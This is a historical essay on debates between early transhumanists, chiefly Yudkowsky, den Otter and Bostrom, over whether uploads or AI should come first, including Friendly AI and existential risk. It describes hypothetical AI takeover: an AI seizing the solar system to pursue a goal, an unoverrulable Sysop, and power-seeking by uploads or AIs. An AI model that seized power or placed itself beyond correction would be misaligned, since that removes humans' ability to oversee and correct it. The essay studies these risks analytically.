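The argument resumed on 22 July, when den Otter repeated his proposal and wondered why so many fierce individualists were eager to put themselves at a machine's mercy. In a long reply on 28 July, Yudkowsky began with the risk to the first uploads, whom he called suicide volunteers. He thought that rough, destructive scans would probably arrive before safe ones, and that turning a human mind into a Power would require help from an existing Power. If the first uploads were charitable, he argued, it would be much safer to go second.

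Den Otter answered that the procedure could be tested first on animals, then on people who did not grasp what uploading could do for them. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant to grab derelicts off the street. On 1 August den Otter suggested keen computer gamers instead, and said the risk would be small if the brain stayed intact and the person could switch back to it. An upload could then test improvements on slow-running copies of itself, and delete each copy or merge with it afterwards. Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind. Egan's novel *Permutation City* had already shown why they might, through the character Paul Durham.

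Animal tests would also leave out the most dangerous step, which is making a person's uploaded mind thousands of times more powerful. Successfully uploading a chimpanzee would be good evidence that the scan works, but it couldn't show how that increase in power would affect a person's values.

Yudkowsky did not believe a group of uploads could stay synchronised. When den Otter said the group could have 6,000 members, Yudkowsky replied that by the time one computer could secretly run that many people, even spreadsheet programs would be turning into Powers. Den Otter thought that AIs without consciousness might keep the uploads evenly matched for a while, but admitted that each upload would eventually pursue its own interests. He expected them to compromise rather than fight.

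Den Otter's own view of superhuman minds makes this unlikely. In a message to Max More on 1 August, he argued that a sufficiently powerful mind gains nothing from having equals, since it can solve its problems and entertain itself alone. He added that other powerful minds use up resources and may attack it, so a rational one would limit their number. He meant this as a warning about AI, but it also gives each member of the group a reason to get rid of the others, and whoever was slightly ahead would have the best chance of doing so.

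The third difficulty was time. On 23 July Yudkowsky had given dates for each technology, assuming that progress continued at its current rate without a Singularity.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2015 |
| AI beyond human intelligence | 2020 |
| First human upload | 2040 |
| Uploading for the average person | 2060 |

He took the 2040 date from a paper by Merkle, and understood it to mean that uploading one person in that year would take a project the size of the Manhattan Project. In June Yudkowsky had called uploading ten times harder than writing a mind from scratch. For everyone to upload together in 2060, den Otter would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years, hold back AI for 40 years, and spend 20 years stopping dictators and other subscribers from uploading themselves.

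Den Otter replied that he only had to wait for the first wave of uploads in 2040, so he would have to prevent war for 25 years and AI for 20. He called this very hard but feasible, and added with a wink that stopping Yudkowsky from writing an AI wouldn't be difficult. Yudkowsky agreed that one bullet would be enough to stop him, but compared this to steering a car by shooting out its tyres. He said killing him would gain den Otter only a few years, and would end his work on enhancing human intelligence, which den Otter wanted.

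They also disagreed about the risks of delay. Den Otter thought that most people would survive even a full nuclear war, and that people could fight nanotechnological weapons or flee into space, whereas a hostile AI would kill everyone. On 1 August Yudkowsky replied that nuclear weapons had been survivable because only two countries had enough of them to damage the planet, and each had built its arsenal slowly, in view of the other. With nanotechnology, one person in a laboratory might build a complete arsenal within hours. He thought a nanotechnological war was almost inevitable given enough time and could destroy all multicellular life, and he used this as a reason to build AI faster. Bill Joy made a similar argument about small groups the next year, but as a reason for giving up the research.

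Yudkowsky's final objection was that human minds tolerate redesign badly. Vinge had worried that enhanced people would keep their evolved hostility, but Yudkowsky was more afraid that they would go mad. The brain had not evolved to handle changes to its basic structure, so he thought an upload that rebuilt itself ran a far higher risk of destructive insanity than an AI designed for such changes. He wrote that even from a strictly selfish standpoint he would rather trust an AI than an upload, and added, "I'd rather trust an AI than *me*".

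Den Otter saw no reason to trust an AI more than the flawed people who programmed it. That is a fair point about an AI's goals, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's point about its structure, because engineers can make a program easy to modify even if their own brains are not.

In March Yudkowsky had also said he preferred AI because he would trust a mind only if he could see its source code. Seeing the code helps only if somebody has written it in a form that people can understand. Eugene Leitl, a regular on the list, expected people to breed superhuman AI by a kind of artificial evolution, which might produce a mind whose motives nobody could read. The AI of the 2020s has the same problem, because developers train it on data without writing out its motives line by line.

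### One per cent against ten

By Yudkowsky's estimates, AI was ten times as good a bet as uploading, even on assumptions that favoured den Otter's position. He put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at one in a billion if chance alone decided, and at 1 per cent on extremely optimistic assumptions. He put the chance of a benevolent AI at 10 per cent on extremely pessimistic assumptions.

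His actual estimate for AI was higher. He saw so many conflicting arguments that he put the chance of benevolence at 50 per cent, though he admitted that his estimate was 10 per cent on some days and 70 on others.

Den Otter asked whether Yudkowsky would get into a machine that had a 90 per cent chance of killing him. Yudkowsky replied that he would if the alternative had a 99 per cent chance of killing him. Den Otter then disputed the implied 1 per cent chance of survival. He argued that the group could have 600 or 6,000 members instead of six, and that hardly anyone outside transhumanism would want a place in it. He put the chances of survival at better than 10 per cent for everyone, and up to 50 per cent for those who took part.

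A larger group helps with only part of the problem. A participant survives if the project finishes before a war or an AI stops it, the participant gets a place, the upload works, and the uploads do not destroy one another. If these four conditions were equally likely, each would need an 84 per cent chance for the participant to have a 50 per cent chance of surviving. Den Otter didn't estimate them separately.

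His figure for everyone else came from a better argument. If uploads kept their personalities, he wrote, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the selfish ones probably wouldn't risk a deadly conflict over it. If their personalities changed beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than with an AI. Let *k* be the chance that uploads keep their personalities, *g* the chance that they then protect everyone else, and *a* the chance that an engineered AI would be benevolent. If uploads come first, humanity's chance of survival is

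*k* × *g* + (1 − *k*) × *a*.

This is higher than *a* whenever *k* is above zero and *g* is above *a*. Den Otter's assumptions therefore imply that uploads are safer for everyone if they come before AI.

Yudkowsky thought that personalities would probably change beyond recognition, which makes *k* small. He also thought that the project would almost certainly not come first. In August he put his chance of building an AI before nanotechnology arrived at thirty-something per cent. As an example, suppose that this chance is 30 per cent, *k* is 50 per cent, *g* is 80 per cent, and everyone dies if either project comes too late.

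| | AI has a 10% chance of being benevolent | AI has a 50% chance of being benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's chance if AI comes first | 10% | 50% |
| Humanity's chance if uploads come first | 45% | 65% |
| Humanity's chance from starting an AI project | 3% | 15% |
| Chance of coming first that an upload project needs to match it | 7% | 23% |

If *k* is only 10 per cent, the figures in the last row rise to 18 and 28 per cent. So den Otter's plan could be better for humanity even if he had only a modest chance of holding back both war and AI until 2040. The required chance would be lower if some failures merely let an AI arrive first. Den Otter thought he had such a chance, while Yudkowsky thought it was effectively zero. This disagreement affects the result more than anything they said about human nature. Yudkowsky wrote that if uploading were due before AI, he would be a big fan of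 it and treat AI as a toy.

He was right that AI would come well before uploading. But 2015 passed without nanotechnological weapons, so he greatly overestimated the danger of waiting. Even without that threat, den Otter would have had to spend decades stopping everyone in the world from building an AI.

Den Otter's value for *g* also conflicts with his own view of altruism. He had told Yudkowsky that altruism and honour were habits of "tribal monkey-men", and that any superhuman mind that was at all rational would drop them as soon as possible. If he was right, the altruists in his group would not stay altruistic for long, and humanity would have little reason to prefer them to an AI.

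### Whose survival?

Yudkowsky's 1 per cent is the chance that den Otter would be among the first six uploads, while his 10 per cent is the chance that an AI would treat everybody well, including den Otter. The comparison is fair as advice to someone who cares only about himself, and Yudkowsky was trying to persuade den Otter on den Otter's own terms. But it doesn't show what would be best for humanity, because how the first six uploads behave matters far more to everyone else than who they are.

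The two men also valued a delay differently. Den Otter thought that if death was the likeliest outcome, an extra decade was better than nothing. Yudkowsky estimated that humanity had lived about five trillion years of experience, from an average population of 100 million over 50,000 years. Ten more years for six billion people would add about 1 per cent, which he considered insignificant. He then noted, with some sarcasm, that den Otter was calculating only for himself. For someone aged 30, ten more years would add a third to the years already lived.

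Yudkowsky wrote that it was "not my job" to care whether humanity survived. He wanted to serve whatever was right, and since he didn't know what that was, he planned to create a superintelligence that could find out. If it concluded that humans should not continue, he was prepared to accept its judgement. Someone who rejects that goal can still accept his arguments about timing, but has good reason to want better than even odds before letting him start.

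By January 2000 den Otter was willing to assume, for the sake of argument, a 50 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction, though he thought the real chance was much higher. He and Yudkowsky now had a common figure but still drew opposite conclusions. In March 2000 Yudkowsky put the chance of success with a benevolent AI in charge at 30 per cent or more. He gave any particular person at most a 0.1 per cent chance of success by uploading without such an AI, even once the technology existed. The ratio between his two figures had grown from ten to three hundred in eight months. Both pairs of figures were meant as cautious limits, so none of these numbers deserves much weight.

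### Bostrom's proposal

Yudkowsky's case assumed that the chance of a superintelligence being benevolent was fixed, though he stated this only briefly. He accused den Otter of favouring uploading because den Otter thought he could increase its 1 per cent chance, whereas the probability of a friendly superintelligence was "absolute". If so, there was no reason to delay AI to improve that probability.

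On 7 December 1998, Nick Bostrom (1998) told the list that a superintelligence could understand any moral system people gave it, including how they meant it to apply in particular cases. He therefore proposed that people define a system that greatly valued their own survival and their gradual change into posthumans, and give the superintelligence a strong desire to follow it.

Yudkowsky strongly disagreed with this answer. He warned that a careless definition of "human" might force people to live for an unimaginably long time, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom thought the risk was slim and suggested guarding against it with a clause that would let humans or their descendants democratically overrule the other laws. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got the values wrong, Bostrom conceded that the mistake might destroy them.

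Yudkowsky also thought it would be immoral to make sure that the superintelligence was kind to humans and allowed them to upload. Bostrom replied that nobody should expect people to engineer their own martyrdom. He argued that even someone with Yudkowsky's morality should want humans to survive, in case human life turned out to have great moral value. The universe had enough resources to support a few inefficient humans who refused to upload, so little would be lost by keeping them alive.

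Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom wanted to climb aboard while it was still slow and get into the driver's seat. He didn't explain how to make a machine want to follow a moral system, which is the hardest part of his proposal because a mind can understand what people want without caring about it. But he had asked how to make AI safer, a question Yudkowsky and den Otter largely left out in 1999. Den Otter wanted nobody to build AI until he had uploaded, and Yudkowsky said he would oppose anyone who tried to program fixed laws into it. Yudkowsky changed his mind about shaping an AI's goals when he began his work on Friendly AI.

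Bostrom also reversed den Otter's order by putting superintelligence before uploading. He wanted people to be able to upload under the protection of a superintelligence that already valued their survival.

### Who else wanted people to go first?

Den Otter had an enthusiastic supporter in Paul Hughes (1999), who wrote in *IA vs. AI was* on 23 July that he had been promoting intelligence amplification over AI all along. Hughes felt he was in a minority and that this issue had alienated him from the transhumanist movement more than any other. He had little regard for Moravec and Minsky, whom he thought most subscribers worshipped as heroes, and he doubted that AI researchers had people's best interests in mind.

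Billy Brown thought uploading was much harder than its supporters realised. In July he advised den Otter to start with neural interfaces and implants, which he thought would increase people's intelligence long before anyone could upload. He expected that many people would already be running mostly in software by the time a complete upload was possible. Den Otter agreed, and said he had meant this whole range of technologies. Den Otter opposed scanning because it would only upload a copy. He also argued that because uploading was harder than AI, people should put extra effort into uploading and strongly discourage attempts to build conscious machines.

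A gradual approach would be safer for each person, but it would undermine the plan for a simultaneous start. If people added machinery to their brains over many years, some would get better implants, or get them sooner, and den Otter would again be at the mercy of whoever was ahead.

Max More joined the discussion on 28 July and rejected den Otter's assumption that one mind's gain must be another's loss. By that reasoning, More wrote, parents should keep their children ignorant to avoid competition from them. He thought superhuman minds would benefit from having more people to trade with. But he agreed that some of these minds might want to wipe people out, and that people should face this danger from a position of strength. He therefore preferred enhancing humans to building independent superintelligences, though he wasn't sure how much anyone could influence the pace of either. Unlike Moravec,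 he wanted to "*become* something better" rather than be replaced by it.

In reply, den Otter stated the uploads-first position most clearly. He wrote that, to be safe, people should experiment with strong AI only after they had become posthuman themselves. His reason was that posthumans would be powerful enough to protect themselves, whether or not they were good. He added that even if he was wrong about what a rational mind would want, an AI might have a billion other reasons to harm humans. Hanson and Moravec had not asked anyone to wait.

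Leitl shared some of den Otter's fears but not his hopes. John Clark had suggested that uploading would quickly follow nanotechnology. In *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, Leitl (1999) replied that breeding a superhuman AI would be much easier. He thought that a destructive scan or gradual replacement, which might take up to a billion tiny machines inside a living skull, would be hard for people but trivial for an AI. In November he wrote that people could hardly go on living as before alongside a newcomer that ran a thousand to a million times faster. By May 2001 he was warning that AI might emerge explosively, perhaps catastrophically, and wanted people to make themselves less vulnerable first. If AI was as much easier as he had forecast, uploading would probably come too late to help them do that.

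Charles Stross, who had not yet published the stories that became *Accelerando*, doubted both the technology and the danger. On 29 November he asked where all the paranoia was coming from and wrote that nobody yet knew whether uploading was possible. He argued that if structures inside each neuron did important computing, estimates of the brain's complexity might be ten or twelve orders of magnitude too low, and a superhuman mind would be much less superior to people than den Otter feared. If Moravec's lower estimate was right, there would be plenty of computing power for everyone, and it might be many years before uploads needed enough resources to affect people who hadn't uploaded. Den Otter, however, was afraid of what would happen after those years.

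### Yudkowsky offers to help

Stross had interrupted a thread called "Uploads and betrayal", in which Yudkowsky was still calling den Otter's plan technologically impossible. But Yudkowsky also offered to help if the group ever got that far. He would put all its members through the uploading machinery, start them at the same moment and walk away. They could also upload him without upgrading him, and he would act as a judge to make sure they all advanced together. If they didn't trust him, he could write an AI to do the job.

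On 1 December den Otter replied that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide almost anything in the AI's source code, so people would still have to trust him. But he thought Yudkowsky was probably more trustworthy than most people. He called a specialised AI for uploading an elegant compromise and offered to help build it however he could. He had proposed simultaneous uploading so that nobody would have to trust anyone, but he was now willing to let his main opponent or an AI run it.

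## How did the Friendly AI programme change the argument after 2000?

In 1999 Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to work out for itself what was right, and he was prepared to accept its judgement even if it went against humanity. By 2001 he thought programmers had to design an AI to be benevolent. This gave him a new argument against uploading people first, which was that a machine whose motives people had chosen could be made safer than a human mind, whose motives nobody had planned.

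### From a deadline to an institute

In *SITE*, a message to the Extropians list on 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced a plan to reach the Singularity through open-source AI, which he hoped would start an industry. His target date was 2010, if work began soon. He wrote in the plan, *The Plan to Singularity*, that he intended to spend his life making this future real.

The first message on SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", went out on 6 February. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July. In April 2001 an Extropians subscriber who signed himself Paul listed some recent SL4 topics, including open-source "seed AI", the public's reaction to the Singularity, and how the institute should handle the media. A seed AI is a program that can understand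 and rewrite itself, so that each version can design a better one.

In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky listed the institute's subjects as seed AI, the Singularity and *Friendly AI*, his term for AI engineered to be benevolent and to stay so. He added that the institute was starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects.

### Designing what a machine wants

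In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained the programme at nearly book length. He ruled out any safeguard that would work only while the AI was unintelligent or misinformed, because a self-improving AI would not stay that way. He also assumed that nobody could restrain it by force. The AI therefore had to want to be benevolent, and its makers would already have failed if it ever stopped wanting this.

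People often asked Eliezer Yudkowsky why an AI that could rewrite its own goals would keep them. He answered that Gandhi was free to become evil but had no reason to, because he cared about people and would have hurt them. An AI would likewise use its present goals to judge any proposed change to them. This is a good reason to expect benevolent goals to last, but mistaken goals would last for the same reason. Programmers would therefore have to make the AI willing to accept corrections.

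Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat its makers' statements as evidence about what they meant. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, the AI can learn that what people type may differ from what they intend. Later it can learn that programmers also get facts wrong, and eventually that their moral reasoning may contain errors. It would then see its original goals as the work of fallible people, and would want to find and fix the mistakes.

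In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky still hoped that there was an objective morality to discover, but he no longer wanted an AI's good behaviour to depend on it.

In Yudkowsky's scheme, the AI must care what its makers meant before it can learn from their corrections. He expected programmers to build this concern into the goal system explicitly. The trained systems of the 2020s have no such goal system to edit, so their developers would have to instill the concern another way.

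### Humanity's values or one person's

Yudkowsky divided the human mind into three layers: the mental machinery that nearly everyone shares; things that vary by degree, such as the strength of an emotion; and personality, including a person's own beliefs and memories. He wanted an AI's morality to rest on the first two layers and take nothing from its programmers' personalities, so that it would not simply share their opinions.

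He imagined combining the preferences of all humanity. Selfish preferences would mostly cancel out, because each person favours somebody different, while altruistic preferences would reinforce one another, because people who want everyone to do well want much the same thing. He compared the difference to that between ordinary light and a laser.

Nobody could make an upload this way, because it would have one person's entire personality. Den Otter wanted to upload so that he would survive as himself. For everyone else, an upload that became the first superintelligence would give one person, with that person's ambitions and grudges, control over their future.

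But Yudkowsky's method would not remove faults that nearly everyone shares. If most people care little about the suffering of animals, combining their preferences would preserve that indifference. He expected the AI to keep examining the values it had absorbed, but it would start by judging them with standards taken from the same people. At best, the AI would avoid faults that differ from person to person, while an upload might have both kinds.

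### Would it be safer to send an upload first?

In an FAQ, Yudkowsky answered that in an ideal world, a Friendly AI would be so obviously trustworthy that people would send it first even if they had a working uploading machine in front of them.

The AI would earn this trust partly through what he called "wisdom tournaments", in which it would simulate how it would have acted with half its brain shut down, with false information, or with bugs and biases in its moral reasoning. If it still chose well under pressures that would have broken Gandhi, its makers could have some confidence in it.

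Yudkowsky wrote that an upload's morality might fail because the person had been wicked to begin with or because they bungled an attempt at self-improvement. He wanted the risk of a Friendly AI failing to be lower than the risk of an upload failing in either of these ways.

He also thought that power corrupts people because human ancestors who abused it often had more descendants, so evolution built the tendency into the brain. He argued that such a complex trait would no more appear in a program by accident than a pizza would grow on a palm tree. He therefore saw no good reason for a Friendly AI to hold back from gaining as much power as it could as quickly as possible. He admitted that this conclusion depended entirely on power corrupting only humans.

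Vinge had suggested in 1993 that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with evolved instincts, but he had not said how to build one. Yudkowsky now proposed a way. But one of his own examples shows that an AI could be dangerous without an instinct for power. In it, an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computers to do so, killing everyone. The AI seizes power only as a means to solve the problem. Leaving out human instincts would therefore protect people only if the programmers also gave the AI the right goals.

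Members of a community of uploads could check one another, which would give the community an advantage over a single upload. Yudkowsky accepted that groups of people are often more trustworthy than individuals, since people are less likely to believe someone else's excuses than their own. But he thought a single AI could do anything a group could, because its designers could leave out the human habit of making excuses for mistakes.

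His answer compares a finished AI that has passed every test with an upload that nobody has tested. Researchers could test uploads in a similar way by running altered copies, although Egan and Vinge had shown how cruel that might be. An upload would also start with human values, while AI designers would have to give a machine those values for the first time. In practice, the choice would be between an upload and whatever AI had actually been built.

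### The cost of waiting

Yudkowsky was willing to use an AI that was less obviously safe than an upload if the extra risk was small compared with the risk of a catastrophe while waiting for uploading. The catastrophes he had in mind were military nanotechnology, biological warfare and an unfriendly AI built by someone else.

Let *d* be the chance of such a catastrophe in each year of waiting, *T* the number of extra years that uploading takes, and *u* the chance that the first superhuman upload goes disastrously wrong. If people wait for uploads, humanity's chance of survival is

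(1 − *d*)<sup>*T*</sup> × (1 − *u*).

In 1999 Yudkowsky expected the first upload to come 20 years after superhuman AI. Suppose that he was right about the gap and that *u* is, say, 10 per cent.

| Chance of catastrophe in each year of waiting | Humanity's chance if it waits for uploads | Risk of failure at which AI would be an equally good choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88% | 12% |
| 1% | 74% | 26% |
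| 5% | 32% | 68% |

If waiting for uploading is almost safe, the AI has to be nearly as reliable as the upload. But if each year of waiting carries a 5 per cent risk, even an AI that will probably kill everyone is the better choice. So Yudkowsky could prefer AI even if he thought an upload would be much safer once it existed.

Uploading also seemed to require the nanotechnology he feared. The standard method he described was gradual replacement by tiny medical robots, and people who could make those could probably make nanotechnological weapons too. He argued that people should tackle AI first, because a safe AI would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the dangers of AI.

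Yudkowsky had another reason for hurrying. Faster computers let researchers make up for a lack of understanding with brute force, which makes AI easier to build but doesn't help them work out how to give it good motives. With enough computing power, a project could breed an AI, as Leitl had expected, and Friendliness would be harder to achieve that way. Eventually someone might even create an AI by accident. Yudkowsky thought that if careless projects gained a large advantage in speed, humanity might survive a race between ten leading projects, but not a hundred.

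This warning has held up better than the dates he predicted. The AI systems of the 2020s owe much of their ability to enormous computing power, and their developers do not fully understand how they work. But the warning supports starting early on a theory of Friendly AI more clearly than it supports building a Friendly AI early, because a project that hurries to build an AI before the theory is ready is itself careless.

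Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Bill Joy's proposal of relinquishment because it assumed that "we" could decide not to develop a technology. He wrote that humanity had no such unity, and he wanted to see the whole world give up nuclear weapons first as a test case. If only some countries gave up AI, computers would keep improving and less careful groups would build it. He thought people who found every risk of extinction equally unacceptable might reject a definite 20 per cent risk in favour of a policy with a 5 per cent chance of no risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk, even though the total risk would then be about 86 per cent. He proposed "selective support" instead, which meant choosing the technology that ought to come first and helping it along.

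### Uploading under an AI's protection

Yudkowsky still wanted people to be able to upload, but he wanted a Friendly AI to make it safe first. In his favourite scenario, the AI becomes a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It offers everyone alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading with a six-billionth share of the solar system.

Yudkowsky developed the idea of a Sysop partly because he doubted that the peace between the software communities in Egan's *Diaspora* would last. If each new superintelligent AI founded its own community, one of them would sooner or later be an aggressor. If every community had perfect defences, a cruel ruler could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody could rescue them. A Sysop would prevent both the attacks and the torture by refusing to carry them out.

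A Friendly AI could also deal with the poverty that Hanson expected unlimited copying to cause. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the solar system once among the people alive at the Singularity and keeping track of property after that. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would have to hand over at least enough computing power for that citizen to live on, so no copy would start life with nothing, as Hanson's indebted copies might. People who made many copies would use up their own share.

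All this depends on a single authority, the Sysop, that nobody could resist. Yudkowsky denied that he or any other programmer would be imposing it. He argued that the AI would create a Sysop only if it concluded that this was best for people, and he thought it might be persuaded by evidence that no single power could be trusted. But anyone who disagreed with the AI's conclusion could not overrule it.

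### Bostrom's self-improving upload

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described in more detail how an upload could threaten everyone. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His categories included "bangs", which are sudden extinctions, and "shrieks", in which some kind of posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.

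The first "shriek" on Bostrom's list is a takeover by an upload. If uploads arrived before human-level AI, their owners could enhance them by running them faster, giving them more computing resources or streamlining their design. Past a certain point, an enhanced upload could work out how to improve itself, and each improved version would be better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload might become superhuman while everyone else remained at roughly human level. It could then invent powerful new technologies and stop anyone else from uploading. The future would reflect the wishes of one selfish person, and Bostrom thought that in the worst case this could be worse than no future at all.

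An upload could be dangerous even if the scan worked perfectly. Bostrom assumed that a successful upload would keep the original person's memories, skills and values. If that person was selfish, the upload might do harm without going mad or being corrupted by power.

Bostrom ordered his lists roughly by probability. Among the shrieks, he ranked a takeover by an upload above a badly programmed superintelligence. He also listed the latter as the fourth most likely bang, but included no upload among the bangs. In his scheme, the typical disaster with an upload is a permanent tyranny, while a disaster with an engineered AI could also mean extinction. He did not say which kind of mind was safer overall.

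He also warned that a small group could choose the goals of the first superintelligent AI and impose its own values on the world. The selfish upload poses much the same danger, because in both cases a sudden change gives a few people control. Starting with a human mind does nothing to prevent this.

Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom thought that governments probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but might influence which technologies came first. He proposed *differential technological development*, or slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, he wanted researchers to develop defences against nanotechnological weapons before many countries could build them, and vaccines before new biological weapons appeared.

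By this reasoning, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. People would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and it could help them with other dangers, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology might need to come first if it was important to reach superintelligence through uploading instead of AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier. He left open whether taking the uploading route was important.

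Bostrom was more definite about intelligence amplification. He saw a strong initial case for pursuing it as vigorously as possible, along with information technology and surveillance, because it could reduce many kinds of risk. His safety argument for improving human minds depended on people becoming better at solving problems. He did not claim that human motives were safer than a machine's.

Yudkowsky cited Bostrom's ranking of the ways humanity might die out, and Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments on his paper. Their agreement that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

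### Theory before code

In 2001, Yudkowsky had expected Friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming time needed for the rest of the AI. He had also hoped to be able to say afterwards that the project had never come close to failing.

By May 2004 the Singularity Institute was more cautious about starting its AI project. In *The SIAI Voice* (2004), a newsletter posted to SL4, the institute said the theory of Friendly AI had to be "sufficiently complete" before it could responsibly begin. It asked major donors to match other people's gifts, up to $10,000, so that it could pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary while he worked on the theory. In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he admitted that even after he took up Friendly AI he had not emotionally believed that he could fail.

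This caution weakened his case for putting AI first. He had argued that AI would come long before uploads. But if the theory of Friendly AI took decades to develop, only carelessly built AI was sure to come that early, and Friendly AI might arrive no sooner than the first upload.

By 2010 people at the Singularity Institute and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, agreed in hoping that uploads would come before AI. They tentatively thought that a world order built around uploads was more likely to turn out well than an AI whose makers had chosen the easiest design instead of the safest. They were much less sure that speeding up uploading research was the best way to reduce the risk. One worry was that learning enough about the brain to copy a person would first let somebody build an unsafe AI that worked like a brain but wasn't a copy of any particular person.
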